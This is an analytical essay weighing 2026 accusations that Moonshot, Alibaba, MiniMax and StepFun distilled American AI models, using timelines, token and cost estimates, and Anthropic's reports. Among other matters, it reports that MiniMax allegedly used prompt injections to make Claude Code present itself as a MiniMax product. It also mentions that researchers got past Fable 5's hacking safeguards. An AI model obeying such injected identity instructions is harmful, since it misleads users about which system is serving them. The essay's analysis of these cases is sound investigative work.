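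The agencies list 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, but some are duplicates. Nano Banana is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is Sonnet 4.5 with written-out reasoning switched on. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so by "GPT-3" the agencies may mean GPT-3.5 or o3.

Seven of the 18 models on the list were released before K2, ten in August and September 2025, and only Fable 5 after that. A company that wanted the best answers from American models is unlikely to have ignored every model released in the eight months before Fable 5. The agencies probably compiled most of the list from evidence gathered in late 2025 and added Fable 5 later.

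### Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends it for all customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 in its apps and API |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
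| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights and technical report |
| 8 September | The NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the accusation |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its own report on Moonshot |

The suspension had nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards against hacking. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut everyone off. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was therefore available for a little over three days in June and fifteen in July before K3's launch.

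Kratsios made his accusation on X six days after the launch. Quartz (2026) reports his claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired banned Nvidia Blackwell servers in Thailand. CyberScoop dates the accusation to June, before K3's public release. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights on 22 July, so Kratsios cannot have based the charge on examining them. The next day, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers were pointing to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead.

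Kratsios's two allegations are partly competing explanations for Moonshot's model. A large supply of Nvidia's best chips would largely explain how a startup trained one of the biggest open-weight models ever released, and a company with plenty of computing power has less need to distill another company's model.

Randy Xia, a member of the Moonshot team, replied with a joke, reported in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia wrote that since Fable 5 came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, a Guinness world record. Xia left out the three days in June. More importantly, a lab can benefit from a teacher model without building its whole model in that time, so it matters which parts of K3's training were still unfinished when Fable 5 became available.

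### How far Fable 5's answers could have got

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used RL to train nine specialised versions of the model, then distilled one model from these nine in-house teachers, according to a set of outside notes on the report, *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* (2026).

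| Part of K3's development | Could it contain American models' outputs? | Could it contain Fable 5's? |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the network | No, because it is not training data | No |
| Pretraining | Yes, through web pages or text added on purpose | Almost certainly not |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, as example answers | Only if Moonshot did some of it after 9 June |
| RL on nine specialised models | Yes, as tasks or grades, but the attempts are the model's own | Yes, in the final weeks |
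| Distilling the nine into one | Indirectly, through what the nine had learned | Yes, indirectly or as extra examples |

A rough calculation shows why pretraining is so unlikely. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. If K3 read as many tokens as K2 did, 15.5 trillion, its pretraining needed

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take 28 days. Even if Moonshot had started on the day Fable 5 came out, it would have had nine days left for all the other stages. Moonshot also says in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level GPU code. K3 must therefore have been good at programming well before it was finished.

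Fine-tuning is much quicker. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Moonshot, an average of 250,000 a day. Suppose Moonshot had sent all of that traffic to Fable 5 whenever the model was available, and each reply had been 2,000 tokens long.

| Period | Exchanges | Output tokens | Price at $50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June (three days) | 750,000 | 1.5 billion | $75,000 |
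| 1–15 July | 3.75 million | 7.5 billion | $375,000 |
| Total | 4.5 million | 9 billion | $450,000 |

Nine billion tokens is about twice what DeepSeek used to turn ordinary Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models. Training K3 on that many tokens once, using the same ten thousand chips, would take about 23 minutes in theory, or under four hours at a tenth of that efficiency. So Moonshot had time to collect a useful amount of Fable 5 data and train on it.

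The June data would have been the most valuable, because more than a month remained for RL afterwards. The July data could have been used in a last round of fine-tuning, or to supply tasks and grades for RL already under way. Moonshot also kept working on K3 after the launch, since it promised low-effort and high-effort modes in later updates and did not publish the weights until 27 July.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer any request that looked like part of a distillation attempt, and would tell the user. Anthropic has not said how many such requests it recognised, so it is unclear how much this reduced the supply of Fable 5 answers.

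Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3 late in its training, perhaps noticeably, but K3's general knowledge and most of its ability must have come from elsewhere. Moonshot already had good models by then. When Anthropic investigated the hacking problem in June, it found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests.

### Anthropic's two accounts

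In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, compared with 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the prompts targeted agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer vision, and agents that operate a computer on their own. The campaign later narrowed, and Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If each reply were 2,000 tokens long, 3.4 million replies would total 6.8 billion tokens.

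The traffic came through hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If that is right, the campaign involved more than a few junior engineers acting on their own. But Anthropic has not published the metadata or said how many of the accounts carried it. A senior engineer who used Claude for everyday programming through the same reseller could have left the same traces, so the attribution depends heavily on whether that person can be linked to the other accounts.

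In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude and giving Claude's replies to people who thought they were using Kimi, as it says DeepSeek also did. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which would look much like ordinary use. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges, recovered the reasoning that Claude normally hides, and used it to train its models.

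Anthropic gives two examples of the conversations that passed through. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer for a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords. These details make the account more credible, because Anthropic is unlikely to have invented conversations that Chinese investigators could check with the people involved.

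It is less clear how much of the traffic Moonshot used for training. The 300,000 forwarded requests are about 1% of the 23 million exchanges, and Anthropic does not break down the rest. A company short of chips might also forward customers' requests to a competitor to keep its service running. Moonshot's alleged recovery of the hidden reasoning is better evidence of distillation, because customers had no use for that reasoning.

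Anthropic's September report does not support the agencies' claim about Fable 5. Anthropic says that the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus, and that the campaigns it found since February targeted Opus-class models. According to the report, only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related but more restricted model, Mythos. The only attempts on Fable it describes were by Z.AI, which reportedly gave up. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so when Kratsios made his accusation on 22 July, the company would still have had every request since the model's return.

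The agencies could have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, such as an informant or records from Moonshot's internal platform. The fallback to Opus 4.8 is another possible explanation. If Moonshot sent requests to Fable 5 and Anthropic's software passed them to Opus, Moonshot's records might list Fable 5 while Anthropic counted the answers as Opus. In that case, Moonshot tried to distil Fable 5 but received most of its answers from the model's predecessor.

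The better-supported accusation is that Moonshot trained on Opus during K3's final months. But the agencies' list for Moonshot includes only one Opus model, Opus 4.1 from August 2025, and Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi model received the data it describes.

### GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and the model in between

The release dates are consistent with the claim about K2, since GPT-4o had been available for 14 months when K2 came out. If Moonshot's campaign began only in mid-2025, it had very little time before K2's release, but the agencies say "at least" mid-2025, which allows for an earlier start.

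*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the model's technical report, describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, then producing synthetic agentic data at large scale and running RL in real and simulated environments. According to the report, Moonshot's earlier K1.5 model and other in-house models wrote candidate answers for fine-tuning, and language models or people then judged them. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes the simulated environments for tool use as a main driver of K2's later training.

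In those simulations, one language model plays a user who wants a flight changed, another imitates the airline's booking software, and a third grades how well the assistant did. GPT-4o could have filled any of these roles, and it was cheap and reliable enough to do so at scale. It would have been a less obvious choice for writing K2's best answers to programming tasks, because Claude was better at programming. Moonshot published K2's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check which models it used.

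K2's pretraining data could also contain GPT-4o output without any campaign, if it included AI-written web pages like those DeepSeek acknowledged collecting for V3. The agencies do not say whether they mean that kind of exposure, but their word "extracted" suggests something more deliberate.

The release dates of the other teacher models point to Kimi K2.5, which the agencies don't mention. It came out in January 2026, a few months after most of the listed American models and about a month before Anthropic's first accusation. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), emphasises vision and agents, and reports leading results in turning images and videos into working code. This closely matches the capabilities Anthropic listed as Moonshot's targets, but it is only modest evidence, because every large developer was working on agents and coding that winter. Computer vision is a little more distinctive,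 since Anthropic did not list it among DeepSeek's or MiniMax's targets.

### An American model that anyone may download

The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Many academic papers cite its page there, including *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026).

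A company can download gpt-oss-20b and run it on its own machines without an OpenAI account or a reseller. It can then read the model's full chain of thought and see the probability of every token. The agencies define the wrongdoing largely by unauthorised access and breach of the provider's terms, and neither applies to a downloaded copy. Training on the model's answers might technically be distillation, but OpenAI permitted it when it chose the licence. If the agencies counted such answers in their total of "billions of tokens", that part of the total was legitimate.

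This affects only one entry on the list, not the allegations about Claude, Gemini and the closed GPT models. Moonshot could have reached gpt-oss-20b through a reseller that also sold it forbidden models, and the agencies may object to the reseller. But they do not explain this, and a reader relying on the list alone would conclude that Moonshot needed to evade controls to use all 18 models.

The entry also hints at the source of the agencies' evidence. OpenAI cannot see who runs a downloaded model, so its account records would not normally reveal that Moonshot was using gpt-oss-20b. The model would, however, appear alongside others in the settings of Moonshot's internal platform or on a reseller's menu. If the agencies' list came from such a source, that would also explain why it gives one Google model under two names and treats a mode of Sonnet 4.5 as a separate model. If so, the government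 may have had a view of Moonshot's systems that American providers lacked. But a menu shows which models a company could use, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it trained on.

Gpt-oss-20b would have been a poor teacher for a model as large as K3. Moonshot would more plausibly have used it for simple tasks such as sorting prompts or discarding bad data.

### Moonshot's response and the tests of K3

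Apart from Xia's joke, Moonshot has said very little. It declined to comment to AFP in September, and it did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, although that article was mainly about Moonshot's decision to give K3 away. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the Chinese government responded on Moonshot's behalf in July, insisting that China's AI sector had made its progress independently.

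The technical report is the nearest thing to a defence. Moonshot attributes K3's efficiency to the network's design and to "refined training and data recipes", which together allegedly get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing as K2 did. Distillation could not have supplied the design. codepointer notes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that Moonshot ran its agentic RL inside 51 million sandboxes, small isolated computers where the model can try things safely. RL on that scale is very expensive and hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Moonshot's development. The RL would still have needed tasks and probably some worked examples to start from. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot described how it collected its training data but did not release the data.

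Outside tests of K3 have mostly measured how good it is, which is little evidence of where its abilities came from. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind comparisons run by the company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, including Fable 5. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But a student model can beat its teacher at tasks that software can check. Front-end coding is also partly a matter of taste, and the Berkeley experiments of 2023 showed how easily a student can copy a style that people like.

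Moonshot's own benchmark results are also ambiguous. K3 beat Fable 5 on three of eight coding tests but scored only 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard multi-subject test, against Fable 5's 53.3%. A distilled model that had picked up skills without the knowledge behind them might show this pattern, but so might a model built mainly for programmers. K3 scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with 93.5% to Fable 5's 92.6%, but that comparison is unreliable because Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

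Comparing K3 with Claude on traits such as word choice and habits of reasoning would test the accusation more directly. But Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude, and if so, anyone who ran this test through Moonshot's own service in July might have been comparing Claude with itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the weights that Moonshot published on 27 July. A strong resemblance would then show that Claude's writing had reached K3, but it would be very hard to tell whether it came from Fable 5, from a year of alleged queries to Sonnet and Opus, or from the web.

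## The case against Alibaba

Anthropic attributes more than six times as much traffic to Alibaba as to Moonshot, the next largest source it reports. Yet the NSA, CISA and FBI devote only two sentences to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group that makes the Qwen models. They say that in late 2025 it distilled Claude models and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's software engineering, customer-service dialogue and "image/character creation". They don't say how many exchanges this involved or which version of Qwen benefited.

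Customer service is a plausible target for a company that runs some of the world's largest shopping sites. Image creation is a stranger one, because Claude doesn't produce pictures. Alibaba could have used Claude to write captions for training an image generator, and "character" may refer to the personas of role-playing chatbots, but the agencies don't explain.

All the published figures come from Anthropic and cover a later period. They make it more plausible that Alibaba was already distilling Claude by late 2025, but they aren't direct evidence of it.

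### Two overlapping counts

Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the period and the totals. Anthropic gave much larger totals in its September misuse report.

| | June letter | September report |
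|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
| Exchanges | More than 28.8 million | More than 151 million |
| Average per day | 640,000 | 1.64 million |
| Busiest day | Not reported | Nearly 3 million |
| Fraudulent accounts | Almost 25,000 | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, an unstated number in another |

The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding the totals would probably count many exchanges twice. Anthropic doesn't say whether the September figure includes the exchanges counted in the letter. The combined total from 22 April to the end of July is between 151 million and 180 million.

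If the June count was complete, Alibaba sent at most 28.8 million exchanges in the shared period. It must then have sent at least 122 million in the remaining 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Such an increase would be surprising after a public accusation, especially as Anthropic had meanwhile cut off many Chinese users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found May traffic that it had missed in its June count.

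The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic says that Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after losing the pool of nearly 5,000. If the letter's 25,000 accounts all belonged to these two pools, the second had at least 20,000. But the busiest day's traffic came from only about 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 850 exchanges each.

### What Anthropic says the exchanges were for

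According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, making Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly converted the transcripts into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The requests concentrated on software engineering, long agentic tasks and kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Software engineering is the only one of these areas that is also on the agencies' list of abilities.

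The fixed instruction is the best evidence of distillation, because a programmer who wants a bug fixed has no reason to attach it to every request. Anthropic doesn't say how it knows what happened to the transcripts afterwards. It may have learned this from code that Alibaba's engineers showed Claude, since Anthropic says they also used Claude to build internal infrastructure for developing models.

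However, the largest figure, 151 million exchanges, fits poorly with the release dates. Alibaba had announced Qwen3.7-Max by 22 May, and Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 were older. If the exchanges came at an even pace, about three-quarters of them took place after that date, and the share was higher if traffic rose over the summer. Unless Anthropic is including later updates to Qwen 3.7, the data for the three named generations must have come mostly from earlier exchanges, which Anthropic hasn't counted publicly. Most of the summer's traffic would have been useful only for those updates or for a successor.

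### What 151 million exchanges amount to

If each reply was 2,000 tokens long, 151 million replies would contain 302 billion tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, they would cost about $4.5 million, or three cents each. That total is about 12 times the cost of DeepSeek's detected traffic in July on the same assumptions.

Both assumptions could easily be wrong. A coding agent's reply may be a single command of a few dozen tokens, while a reply that writes out all the reasoning for a hard problem can take many thousands. Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is $25 per million output tokens, but a reseller using stolen cards can charge far less.

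| Average reply | Total output | At $5 per million | At $15 per million | At $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 75.5 billion tokens | $0.4 million | $1.1 million | $1.9 million |
| 2,000 tokens | 302 billion | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $7.6 million |
| 5,000 tokens | 755 billion | $3.8 million | $11.3 million | $18.9 million |

The table leaves out the prompts, which can cost more than the replies. A coding agent resends the conversation so far, including any files it has read, each time it calls the model. If the average prompt was 20,000 tokens, Alibaba sent about 3 trillion tokens, which would cost $15 million at the list price of $5 per million. Anthropic charges a tenth of that for text it has recently processed, so the actual bill would depend on how much of the prompts was repeated.

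Even the highest of these figures is small for Alibaba, which said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. It is also small compared with the billions of dollars that US officials think unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's labs, as Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*. If the largest campaign Anthropic has measured used perhaps $5 million to $35 million worth of service, nearly all of the estimated loss must come from business lost to cheaper competitors, which is much harder to measure than unpaid bills.

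The token total is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' "billions of tokens" for all six companies. Even at 500 tokens each, the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba alone would come to 75 billion tokens. The agencies may have written loosely, relied on older data, or counted only material they could tie to training.

Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens, of which 302 billion would be 0.8%. But 302 billion is a very large amount for fine-tuning. Alibaba reported using just over a million examples to fine-tune the previous generation, Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek used 4.3 billion tokens to teach its smaller models to reason. Alibaba could have used hundreds of billions of tokens in the later part of pretraining, when developers feed a model more science, code and reasoning. That stage took about 5 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and 302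 billion would be 6% of it. But Anthropic describes the transcripts as fine-tuning data, and if that is right, Alibaba probably discarded most of them or used much of the traffic for something else.

### Why the raw count misleads

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of agentic work. An agent repairing a program calls the model again after every command, so one repair may take 30 exchanges. Developers also run the same task several times to get at least one good solution, then discard the failed attempts.

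If a fifth of the 151 million exchanges had nothing to do with distillation, about 121 million would remain, or 4 million attempts at 30 exchanges each. If half of those attempts failed, Alibaba would have 2 million usable records. If it tried every task four times, those records would cover at most a million different tasks. These proportions are guesses, but they show how 151 million exchanges could yield only 2 million usable records without anyone having miscounted. That would still be 20 times as many records as Raoof and colleagues used in their open study of agentic training, so the campaign wouldn't be trivial even after a large discount.

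The most serious complication is that some of the traffic may have come from Alibaba employees doing ordinary programming. Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* notes that Claude Code became popular with programmers in China even though Anthropic doesn't allow its use there. If 20,000 of Alibaba's more than 100,000 employees had each used a coding agent that called Claude 100 times a day, they would have produced 2 million exchanges a day, more than the average Anthropic reports. The fixed instruction rules out this explanation for the requests that contained it, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did. For Z.AI, by contrast, it gives a separate count of exchanges that went through one step of the extraction process.

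Alibaba's ban on Claude Code offers a way to test whether employees' everyday coding made up much of the count. *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026) reports, citing a company insider, that the ban was to start on 10 July. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese outlets also reported that Alibaba had told staff to uninstall every Anthropic product. If everyday coding did make up much of the count, traffic should have fallen sharply in mid-July, but the ban would have given the Qwen team no reason to slow an automated pipeline. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing daily totals, but so far it has released only the peak and the three-month sum.

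The ban was a response to hidden code in Claude Code. On 30 June a Reddit user reported finding code that looked for signs of use from China and marked the prompts it sent to Anthropic. It reportedly checked proxy addresses against a list of Chinese companies that included Alibaba. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had started the experiment in March to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, and said it had removed the code. Anthropic hasn't said whether the marks helped it attribute exchanges to Alibaba. If they did, they could have flagged an Alibaba programmer as easily as a distillation pipeline, and perhaps also an unrelated business, since Alibaba rents servers to a large part of the Chinese internet.

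Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, the phone maker, which makes the count even less certain. If Anthropic counted by account, Alibaba's total includes part of that traffic, though counting by the content of the requests would mostly avoid this problem. The total could also be too low, because Anthropic says some Chinese labs buy stored conversations from resellers, and its records would list those under someone else.

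In answer to such doubts, Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns "with high confidence", describes the fixed instruction, and labels the 151 million exchanges "distillation attacks". But in the same case study it also reports Alibaba's use of Claude for research and engineering, and it doesn't say whether the total includes those exchanges. Nor does it say whether the total includes requests that its software blocked, which would have given Alibaba nothing to train on. The figure is best read as the amount of traffic Anthropic linked to Alibaba's operation, which is an upper limit on the training examples Alibaba could have got from that traffic.

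### Alibaba's response

Alibaba has hardly responded. It had no comment for Bloomberg in June, when its shares fell by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong after the accusation became public. It didn't answer the state-run Global Times either, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In July, Tom's Hardware wrote that Alibaba had denied wrongdoing, but quoted no statement, while People Matters wrote that the company had not publicly responded. Tom's Hardware may have confused the accusation with another dispute. In the same weeks, Alibaba was suing the Pentagon over being on a list of companies that allegedly support China's armed forces, and it firmly denied any military connection.

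Others have defended Alibaba. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime of distillation in its September report. The Chinese Foreign Ministry again complained of smears after that report, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Neither Tian nor the ministry is reported to have disputed the number of exchanges or offered another explanation for them.

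The Qwen team is open about using synthetic data from its own models. The Qwen3 report says the team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for pretraining. For fine-tuning, the team filtered candidate solutions written by QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model. It trained the smaller Qwen3 models by distilling the larger ones. The team also recommends using as few examples as possible to introduce long reasoning before RL, advice that fits poorly with collecting 151 million exchanges for that purpose.

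All the teachers named in that report are Alibaba's own models. But the team published it in May 2025, months before the agencies say the distillation took place and a year before the traffic Anthropic counted, so it is not evidence against either accusation.

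## The cases against MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI

The NSA, CISA and FBI devote only a few sentences to each of the other three firms, and the evidence from other sources varies widely by firm. Anthropic says it watched MiniMax gather data for a model it had not yet released, and it has published detailed counts for Z.AI. It does not mention StepFun in either of its reports on distillation. None of the three answered The Next Web's requests for comment, so the only official reply is the Chinese government's general denial.

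### MiniMax from collection to launch

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that makes the M2 series of open-weight models. The agencies say that in late 2025 it distilled reasoning and software engineering capabilities from Claude and Gemini, along with material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to improve M2. They include Gemini 3 Pro among the models it distilled, but Google released that model three weeks after MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025. The claim about Gemini 3 Pro can be right only if the agencies also mean later versions of M2.

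Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about four-fifths of the total for the three firms it accused on the same day. The prompts targeted agentic coding and tool use, including combining several tools in one task. If replies averaged 2,000 tokens, 13 million exchanges would produce 26 billion tokens, about six times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic doesn't say how long the collection took.

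Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. It also says it found the campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model being trained. This would be better evidence than Anthropic has published for most of the other firms.

As with Alibaba, a count alone can't distinguish distillation from ordinary programming. A provider with millions of customers can also easily find a suspicious pattern after a model comes out by searching its old logs until some of the traffic seems to fit.

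Someone who watches from the start can see what the company asks for, when its requests change, when they stop, and what the new model is good at. If the requests concentrate on tool use, tail off as training ends, and are followed by a model that has improved mainly at tool use, training on the replies explains the whole sequence. Everyday programming doesn't, because programmers have no reason to stop when a training run ends. A prediction written down before the launch is even better evidence if it comes true, because it could have been wrong.

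Anthropic says the timing matched but gives no dates, and it names neither the MiniMax model nor the new Claude model released during the campaign. At least three pairs of models are possible.

| MiniMax model | Released | Claude models released in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 (28 days before), Haiku 4.5 (12 days before) |
| M2.1 | 23 December 2025 | Opus 4.5 (29 days before) |
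| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (7 days before) |

Both companies release models so often that a new Claude model came out in the month before each of these launches. A match between their release dates is therefore weak evidence unless the content of the traffic also fits. The agencies' dates and their mention of Gemini 3 Pro point to M2.1, while Anthropic's announcement came 11 days after M2.5.

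MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. According to SecureWorld, the agencies take this as a sign that MiniMax was monitoring providers and had its infrastructure ready. The agencies probably got this detail from Anthropic, so their account shouldn't count as a second observation. The switch does suggest that somebody controlled much of the traffic centrally. A company that wanted the best available teacher would certainly behave this way, but so would programmers, many of whom try a new model on the day it comes out. Anthropic could show whether MiniMax was unusual by publishing how quickly its other heavy users switched.

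Even a complete record of the campaign would not prove that a rise in use just before a launch came from collecting training data. Engineers are busiest then and also test competitors' models, so ordinary use would rise at the same time. The record also would not show how good the model would have been without Claude's answers.

### What MiniMax says about its own teachers

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes MiniMax's training data in detail. For software engineering, MiniMax collected code changes from public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, along with their tests. Agents rebuilt the software environment for each change, and the model received a reward when its own repair passed the tests. MiniMax made more tasks by inserting extra bugs, merging several changes into one, or asking the model to write the test instead of the repair. It also built command-line tasks from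 questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers.

This method could produce a strong coding model without Claude. It also depends on capable models for several steps, such as rebuilding the environments and checking that a task's description matches its tests. MiniMax doesn't name the models it used when it describes these steps.

MiniMax is more open about office work, which covers web research, financial analysis, documents and slides. It says it distilled records of completed tasks "from a rotating set of strong teacher models". For slides, it preferred teachers whose designs had the visual quality it wanted its own model to inherit. So MiniMax confirms that it trained the M2 series partly on the output of stronger models. It doesn't name them in these passages. They could include open-weight models from other Chinese companies, but in late 2025 most of the models clearly better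 than M2 at this kind of work were American and closed.

The admission only partly matches Anthropic's accusation, which is mainly about coding. Both involve tool use, since a model that researches a question online has to search, open pages and combine what it finds.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also alleged that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company that conceals the connection. The service reportedly sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges for training. This is plausible, since Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot also collected customers' exchanges. But the service could also simply be a profitable business, since many people in China want Claude and can't buy it directly. Either way, MiniMax would have good reason to hide its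 ownership, because the service depends on access that its suppliers forbid. Anthropic doesn't give a number of exchanges or name the shell company, so journalists can't look up the company's ownership or test the service.

TechRadar reports that in the spring the State Department sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise concerns about distillation with foreign governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, so the cable may have relied on Anthropic's findings.

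### Using an assistant and training on it

The agencies accuse MiniMax both of distilling Claude Code and of using it for the company's own programming. The two activities differ in where the output goes. If an engineer asks Claude Code to repair MiniMax's billing system, the new code goes into the billing system and M2 doesn't get better at programming. If MiniMax saves the whole session and adds it to M2's fine-tuning examples, training makes M2 more likely to take the same steps.

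Anthropic would receive the same requests in both cases. A company could even decide months later to train on sessions its programmers had saved for another reason. Purpose is therefore hard to infer from a single exchange, but it can be easier to infer from a large number of them. Programmers mostly work on their employer's code and stop once it runs. A collection pipeline is more likely to draw on public projects, attempt each task several times, and ask for explanations that no one will read. Anthropic has described MiniMax's prompts only by subject, so outsiders can't judge which pattern they followed.

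Some uses fall in between. Claude can write the software that runs a training job, which may improve M2 even though M2 isn't trained on any of Claude's text. This isn't distillation, but an American official worried about Chinese progress might care about it just as much. Using Claude to write tasks and tests for RL is closer to distillation, because those tasks and tests shape what M2 learns.

The NSA, CISA and FBI add that MiniMax used prompt injections, instructions slipped into a model's input, to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. This would help someone collecting training examples, because a student model trained on replies that mention Claude may later identify itself as Claude. It would also help a company that wanted to offer Claude to its staff or customers under its own brand, but not an engineer who only wanted working code. The agencies don't say which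 purpose MiniMax had, or whether the attempt worked.

### StepFun and the missing Step 4

StepFun, also based in Shanghai, allegedly distilled four Claude models and five GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model. All nine models came out between August and December 2025, so StepFun could have used any of them in that period.

StepFun doesn't appear to have released a model called Step 4, the alleged student. It published *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) on 29 May, advertising the model's ability to operate terminals, browsers and office software. Its next flagship was Step 5 Preview, announced on 20 September, 12 days after the agencies' accusation. LLM Reference's *Step Models by StepFun*, an outside catalogue, also lists no model between Step 3.7 Flash and Step 5 Preview.

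Step 4 may have been an internal name for a model that StepFun abandoned or released under another number. Chinese companies sometimes skip four in product names because the word sounds like "death". If the agencies took the name from internal documents or staff conversations, they may have known more about StepFun than the public does. The agencies may also have got the name wrong. Outsiders cannot examine a model called Step 4 for signs of Claude or GPT.

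No American company appears to have published figures that support the accusation. Four of the nine teacher models are Anthropic's, so it should have seen some of the traffic. In February it named only DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its September report covers seven firms it had caught since then, after StepFun's alleged campaign had probably ended. Anthropic may have seen suspicious traffic without being able to link it confidently to StepFun, or the requests may have reached Claude through a cloud company that holds the customer records. OpenAI hasn't published a count either.

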